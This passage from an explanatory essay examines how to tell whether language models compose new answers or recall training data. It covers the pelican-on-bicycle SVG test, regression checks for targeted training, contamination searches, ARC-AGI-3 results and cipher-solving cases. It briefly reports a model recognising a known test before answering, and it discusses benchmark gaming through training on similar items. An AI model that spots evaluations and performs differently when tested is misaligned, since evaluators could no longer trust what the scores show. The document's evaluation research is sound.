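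The difference may arise because the digit tasks require the model to apply the second skill to the result of the first, which it never writes down, while a short text can show two forms of argument side by side. *Skill Neologisms* also tested only one pair of natural-language skills, both of them forms of argument.

### A pelican made of coordinates

A request can also become famous enough that developers might train for it. In October 2024 Willison began asking each new language model to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a text file that describes a picture as shapes and coordinates, so a model has to write the drawing as code. In *Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024), Willison explained that he chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such files existed for a model to learn from.

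The early drawings were crude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew the bicycle as two circles and a triangle, and the pelican as an oval with a banana-shaped beak. By October 2026 several models were drawing a correct bicycle frame with the pelican's feet on the pedals.

By then the request was well known, and readers often suspected that companies trained for it. Willison argued in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025) that a company that did would get caught, because he would try other animals on other vehicles and the drawings would be obviously worse. He also pointed out that even the best pelicans still looked awful, and quoted an OpenAI employee who denied that the company optimised for SVG art. The poor drawings were always weak evidence against such training, since a company could have trained for the request and done it badly, and the drawings have since improved.

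In April 2026, a small Qwen model on Willison's laptop drew a better pelican than Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.7 (*Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican*, 2026). That made him a little suspicious, so he tried one of his secret backup requests, a flamingo on a unicycle, and Qwen won again. The second win makes it less likely that Qwen had merely memorised the pelican, but the check is narrow because the two requests are so similar.

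### Eight animals on six vehicles

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, compared the famous request for a pelican on a bicycle with 47 others. The requests paired eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). Seven models, each from a different company, drew every pair three times, producing 1,008 drawings. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

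The pelican ranked sixth among the eight animals, the bicycle fifth among the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd among the 48 pairs. These ranks don't rule out special training, because the pair may be hard to draw. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycles. The plane came last partly because some models took "on a plane" to mean on a flat surface.

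To separate difficulty from special training, Castillo fitted a regression to all the drawings:

score = model + pair + pelican gain + bicycle gain + extra gain on the famous pair + error

The "model" term measures how well a model draws in general. The "pair" term has a separate value for each of the 48 pairs and measures how hard that pair is for all the models. Each model also has its own three gains, which apply only to its drawings of pelicans, bicycles and pelicans on bicycles.

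Suppose one model beats the average model by 0.3 points on requests with neither a pelican nor a bicycle. It leads by 0.4 on pelicans with other vehicles and by 0.5 on other animals with bicycles. Its pelican gain is then 0.1 and its bicycle gain 0.2, so it should lead by 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6 on a pelican riding a bicycle. If it leads by 1.0, the extra gain is 0.4. A large extra gain would suggest that the company had trained for that picture.

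| Gain | Lowest model | Highest model | Significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelicans | −0.11 | +0.14 | none |
| Bicycles | −0.18 (Grok 4.5) | +0.27 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | one (p = 0.022) |
| Extra gain on the famous pair | not given | +0.35 (GLM-5.2) | none (p = 0.12 for GLM-5.2) |

With 21 tests at the 5% level, chance alone should produce about one significant result. The p-value for Gemini's bicycle gain is also well above the threshold of about 0.002 that Castillo calculated to allow for the number of tests.

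Castillo then looked for signs of a memorised scene. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which was true of no other pair. But 81% of all bicycle drawings faced right, as did 78% of pelican drawings, and in two other pairs all but one drawing faced the same way. Photographs of bicycles usually show the right side, where the chain is, so the direction could reflect a default for bicycles. Other pairs also had recurring details. Every drawing of a flamingo on a boat included a sun, and 38% of the cats on bicycles had a basket.

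### What the grid can't detect

Each model's extra gain depends on only three drawings of the famous pair, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% intervals extend about 0.6 points either way on average, on a scale with a maximum difference of four points. A true gain of 0.6 would be statistically significant only about half the time. The test therefore rules out a large advantage for any one model but cannot reliably detect a modest one.

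The regression also measures each model against the average of the seven. If every company had trained for the pelican and gained a full point, the regression would treat the pair as one point easier and find no extra gain for any model. The pair's low overall rank makes such a shared gain less plausible, since the pair would have had to be even harder before the training. A more direct check would be to test whether the pair scores higher, across all the models, than the scores for the other pelicans and the other bicycles predict.

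Every score came from a single AI judge, and Castillo didn't check whether it would give the same drawing the same score twice. Random errors would make small gains harder to find. The judge belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models tested. A general preference for that model's style would raise all of its scores and leave the gains unchanged, but a preference for only its pelicans would distort the gains.

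The largest gap is that the grid cannot distinguish general training on SVG drawings from a better model. A company that trained its model on drawings of thousands of animals and vehicles would raise its scores across the whole grid, as a company with a better model would. Castillo considers this more plausible than training for the pelican alone, and there is evidence of it at Google. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it advertised the model's animated SVGs. Willison noted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) that Jeff Dean, who leads work on Gemini, posted a video that included a pelican on a bicycle, a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe driving a tiny car. Willison writes in his *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* posts (2026) that Google is the only company whose staff he knows to have worked on SVG specifically.

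### One request or a whole class

If a model had memorised one good drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, it would be retrieving that drawing, and the result would not be evidence of how it handles other pairs. A model trained to draw many animals and vehicles might still compose when it draws a pair left out of that training, as LLaMA-2 did with skills it had never seen combined. To confirm this, a tester would need to know which pairs were left out, and the companies that train the models don't publish that.

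Skill-Mix faces the same problem, although it draws its requests at random. Yu and colleagues released only ten skills and ten topics to discourage special training, but they point out that a fairly small number of random prompts would reveal the full lists (about 520 on average for the 100 topics). Zhao and colleagues then showed that training on a few thousand examples can raise scores even on skills that never appear together in those examples. Training on this type of task can therefore raise scores even though random selection protects the test against memorised answers.

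Drawing a good pelican has become a weaker sign of a model's general ability. Willison found that, until 2026, models that drew better pelicans were mostly more useful too, but he doubted that this was true of the Qwen model that beat Opus. Models can also identify the test. In October 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 began its reasoning, before it drew anything, with "This is the classic pelican-on-bicycle SVG test". Willison responded by adding a request for an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars.

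## What makes an absent request a fair test

Willison reasonably guessed that no SVG of a pelican on a bicycle existed, but a test of composition needs better evidence that the combination is missing from the training data. It also needs a way to interpret failures.

### Searching a trillion tokens

If a model's training text is public, a researcher can search it. Scanning a trillion tokens for every query would be too slow, so search tools build an index first. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced one that handles word sequences of any length. The index is a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. This puts all the occurrences of "pelican riding a bicycle" next to each other in the list. Repeatedly halving the list finds them in about 40 steps, since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion.

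Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, applied the same kind of index to the text that a model writes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. Split the model's answer into tokens.
2. From each token that begins a word, find the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training text.
3. Adjust the runs so that none of them breaks a word.
4. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.

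In the example, a short biography of Celine Dion, the matches include "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988". These are only fragments, so the biography as a whole may still be new, like Kamb and Ganguli's pictures made of patches.

Finding the whole request in the training text proves that it isn't absent. Finding nothing proves only that those exact words don't occur.

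### What exact matching misses

The training text might instead describe a pelican pedalling a bike, or describe it in Spanish. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a training set translated into 36 languages, lists paraphrases and translations among the ways test items get into training data. But the standard filter it uses looks for shared runs of 8 to 13 tokens, and a translated item would share almost none. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds solution fragments, online discussions and synthetic data generated with other models to that list.

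Changing a few names can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens. In longer passages, the new names broke the text into short runs that many files shared, so the true source no longer ranked first.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common such hidden copies are in the public training data of the open model Olmo 3. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that teach a model to solve a test item even though the wording differs. To find them, they converted about 260 GB of text into vectors, picked the passages closest to each test item, and had an AI model judge which were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for 75.9%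 of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises. No published filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

The MBPP figure may be too high. In the researchers' check, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. At that rate, a problem with no duplicates among 100 candidates would appear to have at least one 99.7% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰⁰). A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, so the result depends heavily on how strict that second check was. The figure could also be too low, because the search covered only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and could have missed many duplicates in the rest.

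The training experiments are more convincing. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points when duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, which is the researchers' estimate of the natural rate. Training on passages that covered similar subjects but weren't duplicates made almost no difference. Training on items closely related to a test item can therefore improve a model's accuracy on it, even when the test item is absent from the training data.

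Pictures are harder to search than text because captions leave out much of what a picture contains, as the studies of joint frequency found. For closed models, outsiders can't search the training data even for exact matches, so they rely on proxies such as the number of public repositories in a programming language. A proxy can rank requests from common to rare, but it can't count data that a company has bought or generated.

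Sometimes a model's output reveals that it trained on a test. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives an example from the foundation's puzzles, which are coloured grids that models receive as numbers. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt never mentioned this colour code. No output can show that a model has never trained on a test.

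### What else the test needs

Even a combination that is certainly absent makes a poor test if the tester can't interpret the result.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| A separate test of each part | Weakness on one part can look like a failure to combine parts. |
| A familiar version that matches in every other way | A low score by itself could come from general weakness. The gap between the versions measures the effect of the change. |
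| A separate count of returns to the default | A model that gives a five-legged dog four legs may be recalling a fact. One that gives it seven is counting badly. |
| A control for the output medium | A model may understand "2:35" and still be unable to draw it. |
| Many generated items | Three drawings can't reveal a modest difference, and developers can train on a short fixed list. |
| A human baseline | People also find base 9 harder than base 10, so a drop in accuracy may come from the task itself. |
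| Stated access to tools and written steps | GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100% in Whitespace once it could edit files and run code. |

### A worked example in Morse code

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a language model can combine Morse code with an unfamiliar rule. The tester asks it to decode messages in which every second letter has its dots and dashes swapped.

Morse code suits this purpose because a swap usually turns one letter into another. A is dot-dash, for example, and N is dash-dot. Twenty-two letters form pairs like this, and the tester leaves out the other four (C, H, V and Z). Every message then also has a reading in ordinary Morse, which serves as the default. For the marks `--. -. ..-. ---`, the likely answers are easy to tell apart:

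| Answer | What the model probably did |
|---|---|
| GAFS | It swapped the second and fourth letters, as requested |
| GNFO | It read the marks as ordinary Morse |
| UAQS | It swapped every letter |
| UNQO | It swapped the first and third letters |

To check that a request is absent, the tester searches public training sets for descriptions of the rule it uses, in several wordings and languages. Searching for the messages themselves would show little, because almost any random string of letters is absent. For example, puzzle setters may well have swapped the dots and dashes throughout a Morse code message, but swapping them only in alternate letters is probably much rarer.

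A script produces 400 messages of eight random letters. There are 22⁸, or about 55 billion, possible messages, too many to memorise. Random letters also stop the model from guessing a likely word, as GPT-4 did with shift ciphers.

For comparison with a familiar task, the model also decodes the same 400 lines as ordinary Morse. The marks and the length of the answer are the same in both versions, so trouble with reading marks or writing letters should affect both. The tester can repeat the test with the words "dot" and "dash" in place of the marks to check that the marks aren't the obstacle.

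To test the parts separately, the model decodes single letters, some ordinary and some swapped, and picks out every second item in a list. Suppose it gets 99% of the ordinary letters and 97% of the swapped ones right, and makes no mistakes with the list. If its errors are independent, it should decode about 92% of the ordinary messages (0.99⁸) and about 85% of the altered ones (0.99⁴ × 0.97⁴).

Suppose the model gets 60% of the altered messages right, gives the full ordinary reading for 29%, and makes other errors on 11%. Slips are unlikely to produce a full ordinary reading, since the model would have to miss all four swaps in one message. If it reverted to ordinary Morse on 29% of the messages and decoded the rest at the predicted 85% rate, it would get 0.71 × 0.85, or about 60%, right. Reverting would then explain the whole shortfall from 85%. A model that scored 60% but hardly ever gave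 the ordinary reading would have a different problem, such as losing its place. With 400 messages, the margin of error on the 60% is about five points.

Volunteers decode both versions of the task with a printed Morse chart and no time limit. The tester gives the model the same chart to make the comparison fair. If the volunteers' accuracy falls as far as the model's on the altered version, that version may be harder.

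The tester runs the model once with an immediate answer, once with written steps and once with the ability to run code. A few lines of Python can decode every message, so a perfect score with code would be weak evidence that the model can decode the messages itself. The same problem arises with the Brainfuck generators.

### Famous failures as a biased sample

Many probes became famous because a model failed on them. Suppose people try 100 unusual requests, once each, on a model that gets each one right 90% of the time. About ten will fail, and people will share those. If someone tries those ten again on the same model, about nine will succeed, which could look like rapid progress.

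A tester can avoid this by fixing the list of requests in advance and reporting every result, as Castillo did with the grid of animals and vehicles. Choosing requests because they fail is still a good way to find weaknesses. A request that fails 20 times out of 20 points to a real weakness, however long someone searched for it. But it doesn't show how often models fail at unusual requests.

### What publication does to a test

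*Infini-gram mini* (2025) traces how test items get into training text. Some tests take their questions from the web. Other tests and online quizzes reuse the questions, and blogs and papers quote them as examples, so even a paper that warns about a weakness can contaminate the test for that weakness. Developers who publish their training data miss copies too. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

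Keeping test items secret prevents copying but doesn't stop developers from training on similar ones. In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, from 2019 and 2025, the task was to find the rule behind a few pairs of grids, and official scores came from hidden puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could get around this secrecy. A model writes new puzzles of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of examples. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, deliberately or not, and cites Gemini's knowledge of the colours as one piece of evidence.

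### ARC-AGI-3 and how long novelty lasts

For the third version, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules, the effect of each control and the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The designers tried to keep their games from resembling existing games or each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. Of the 135 games, 25 are public, and the 110 hidden ones use mostly different mechanics. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two people had finished.

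The score for each level compares the number of moves a model makes (a) with the number made by a typical successful person (h):

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that finishes every level in twice as many moves as people do scores only 25%, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean it solved few levels.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
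| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These scores are for hidden games. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 100% is in ARC Prize's *Results*, and Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes the organisation's November announcement.

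The two setups differ in what a model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long history. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

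For GPT-6 Astra, the setup mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Across six reasoning settings, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup and between 96.7% and 99.9% on the adapted one. Extra memory doesn't give a model the rules of a new game, so the adapted scores are fair evidence that it can learn them. The standard scores partly measure how well it performs without its earlier reasoning. They are still useful because a common setup allows fair comparisons between companies, as ARC Prize argued in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

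A leading model mastered the games in about six months. François Chollet, who created the series, had expected it to take about a year, depending on how directly companies targeted the games, according to a quotation on Hacker News.

GPT-6 Astra may have become better at learning unfamiliar rules, or OpenAI may have trained it on many similar invented games. Either could explain why it invented a compact notation for each game's objects and controls and, on the adapted setup, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Hidden games with different mechanics make memorised solutions unlikely, but they can't rule out training on this type of task.

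### Whether odd requests predict anything useful

Few people need altered Morse code decoded, so critics can fairly ask whether success on such requests predicts success on other tasks. Models with similar scores on one test can score very differently on another, even in the same series. In ARC Prize's results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.44% and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, though different setups may account for part of that gap.

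Training for one test may also leave scores on related tests unchanged. When Spiesberger and colleagues raised Olmo 3's score on MuSR, its score on TrueDetective, a test based on detective stories, stayed flat. But Olmo 3 started near chance on TrueDetective (28% against about 24%), so a small improvement in reasoning might not have shown up.

High scores don't guarantee that people will find a model pleasant or easy to use. Mowshowitz reports that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, because it solves very hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much real work. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the earlier model's result impressive but considered its robustness the key unknown.

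The best evidence on the other side comes from ARC-AGI-1, which *ARC-AGI-3* credits with detecting the arrival of reasoning models. Models that answered without extended reasoning did poorly on it, OpenAI's o1 and o3 did much better, and useful coding agents followed. This is a single case, and the people who made the test described it in hindsight.

Unusual requests may be more useful for diagnosing a specific weakness than for ranking models. A model that reverts to ordinary Morse might also miss the one clause where a contract departs from the standard form. Researchers could test this by giving the same models both tasks and checking whether those that revert to the default on one also do so on the other.

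### Questions nobody had answered

Some requests avoid the problem of leaked answers because nobody knows the answer. In autumn 2026 Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, gave GPT-6 Astra a blurry scan of a coded military letter sent in 1809 to Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals. *ChatGPT-6 Astra cracks 217-year-old Napoleonic code in just six hours* (Tyson, 2026) reports that the model solved 24 rows of invented symbols from one image and one prompt. *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (The News International, 2026) adds that the model both transcribed the marks and broke the code, jobs usually done by different specialists.

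The model can't have retrieved the letter's full text unless an unencrypted copy was in print somewhere. The News International writes only that no one had produced a "full reading", so partial readings may have existed. The model could also have learned the knowledge needed to decipher the letter, including the French of the period, the history of the campaign and the standard ways of breaking such codes. A German radio message from the First World War is a clearer case of a new answer composed from existing knowledge. According to Tech Times UK's *GPT-6 Astra Cracks a 108-Year-Old WW1 Cipher* (2026), the model decoded the message with a historical keyword and then matched its contents to naval records from 1918.

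In mathematics, familiar text has sometimes supported the wrong answer. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve the logic problem 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and many published results assumed it. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm for a separate refutation ten days before OpenAI released its own. A model that fell back on the familiar answer would have treated the hypothesis as true. The new proofs may still combine known techniques, which would count as composition.

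Such cases are strong evidence that a model didn't retrieve a whole answer, but they aren't a complete evaluation. They have no matched familiar version for comparison. The sample is also skewed, because news reports mostly cover successes and the best-known probes are mostly failures. The lack of an earlier human solution is a poor baseline too, since an old cipher may have stayed unsolved because few people tried it.

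A list compiled before the models were tested reduces the bias towards successes. Satoshi Tomokiyo keeps such a list of unsolved ciphers online. In The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Tomokiyo said that people using AI had cracked most of it since mid-September. The list also shows which ciphers remain unsolved, so researchers can count failures as well as successes if they record which ciphers people have tried.
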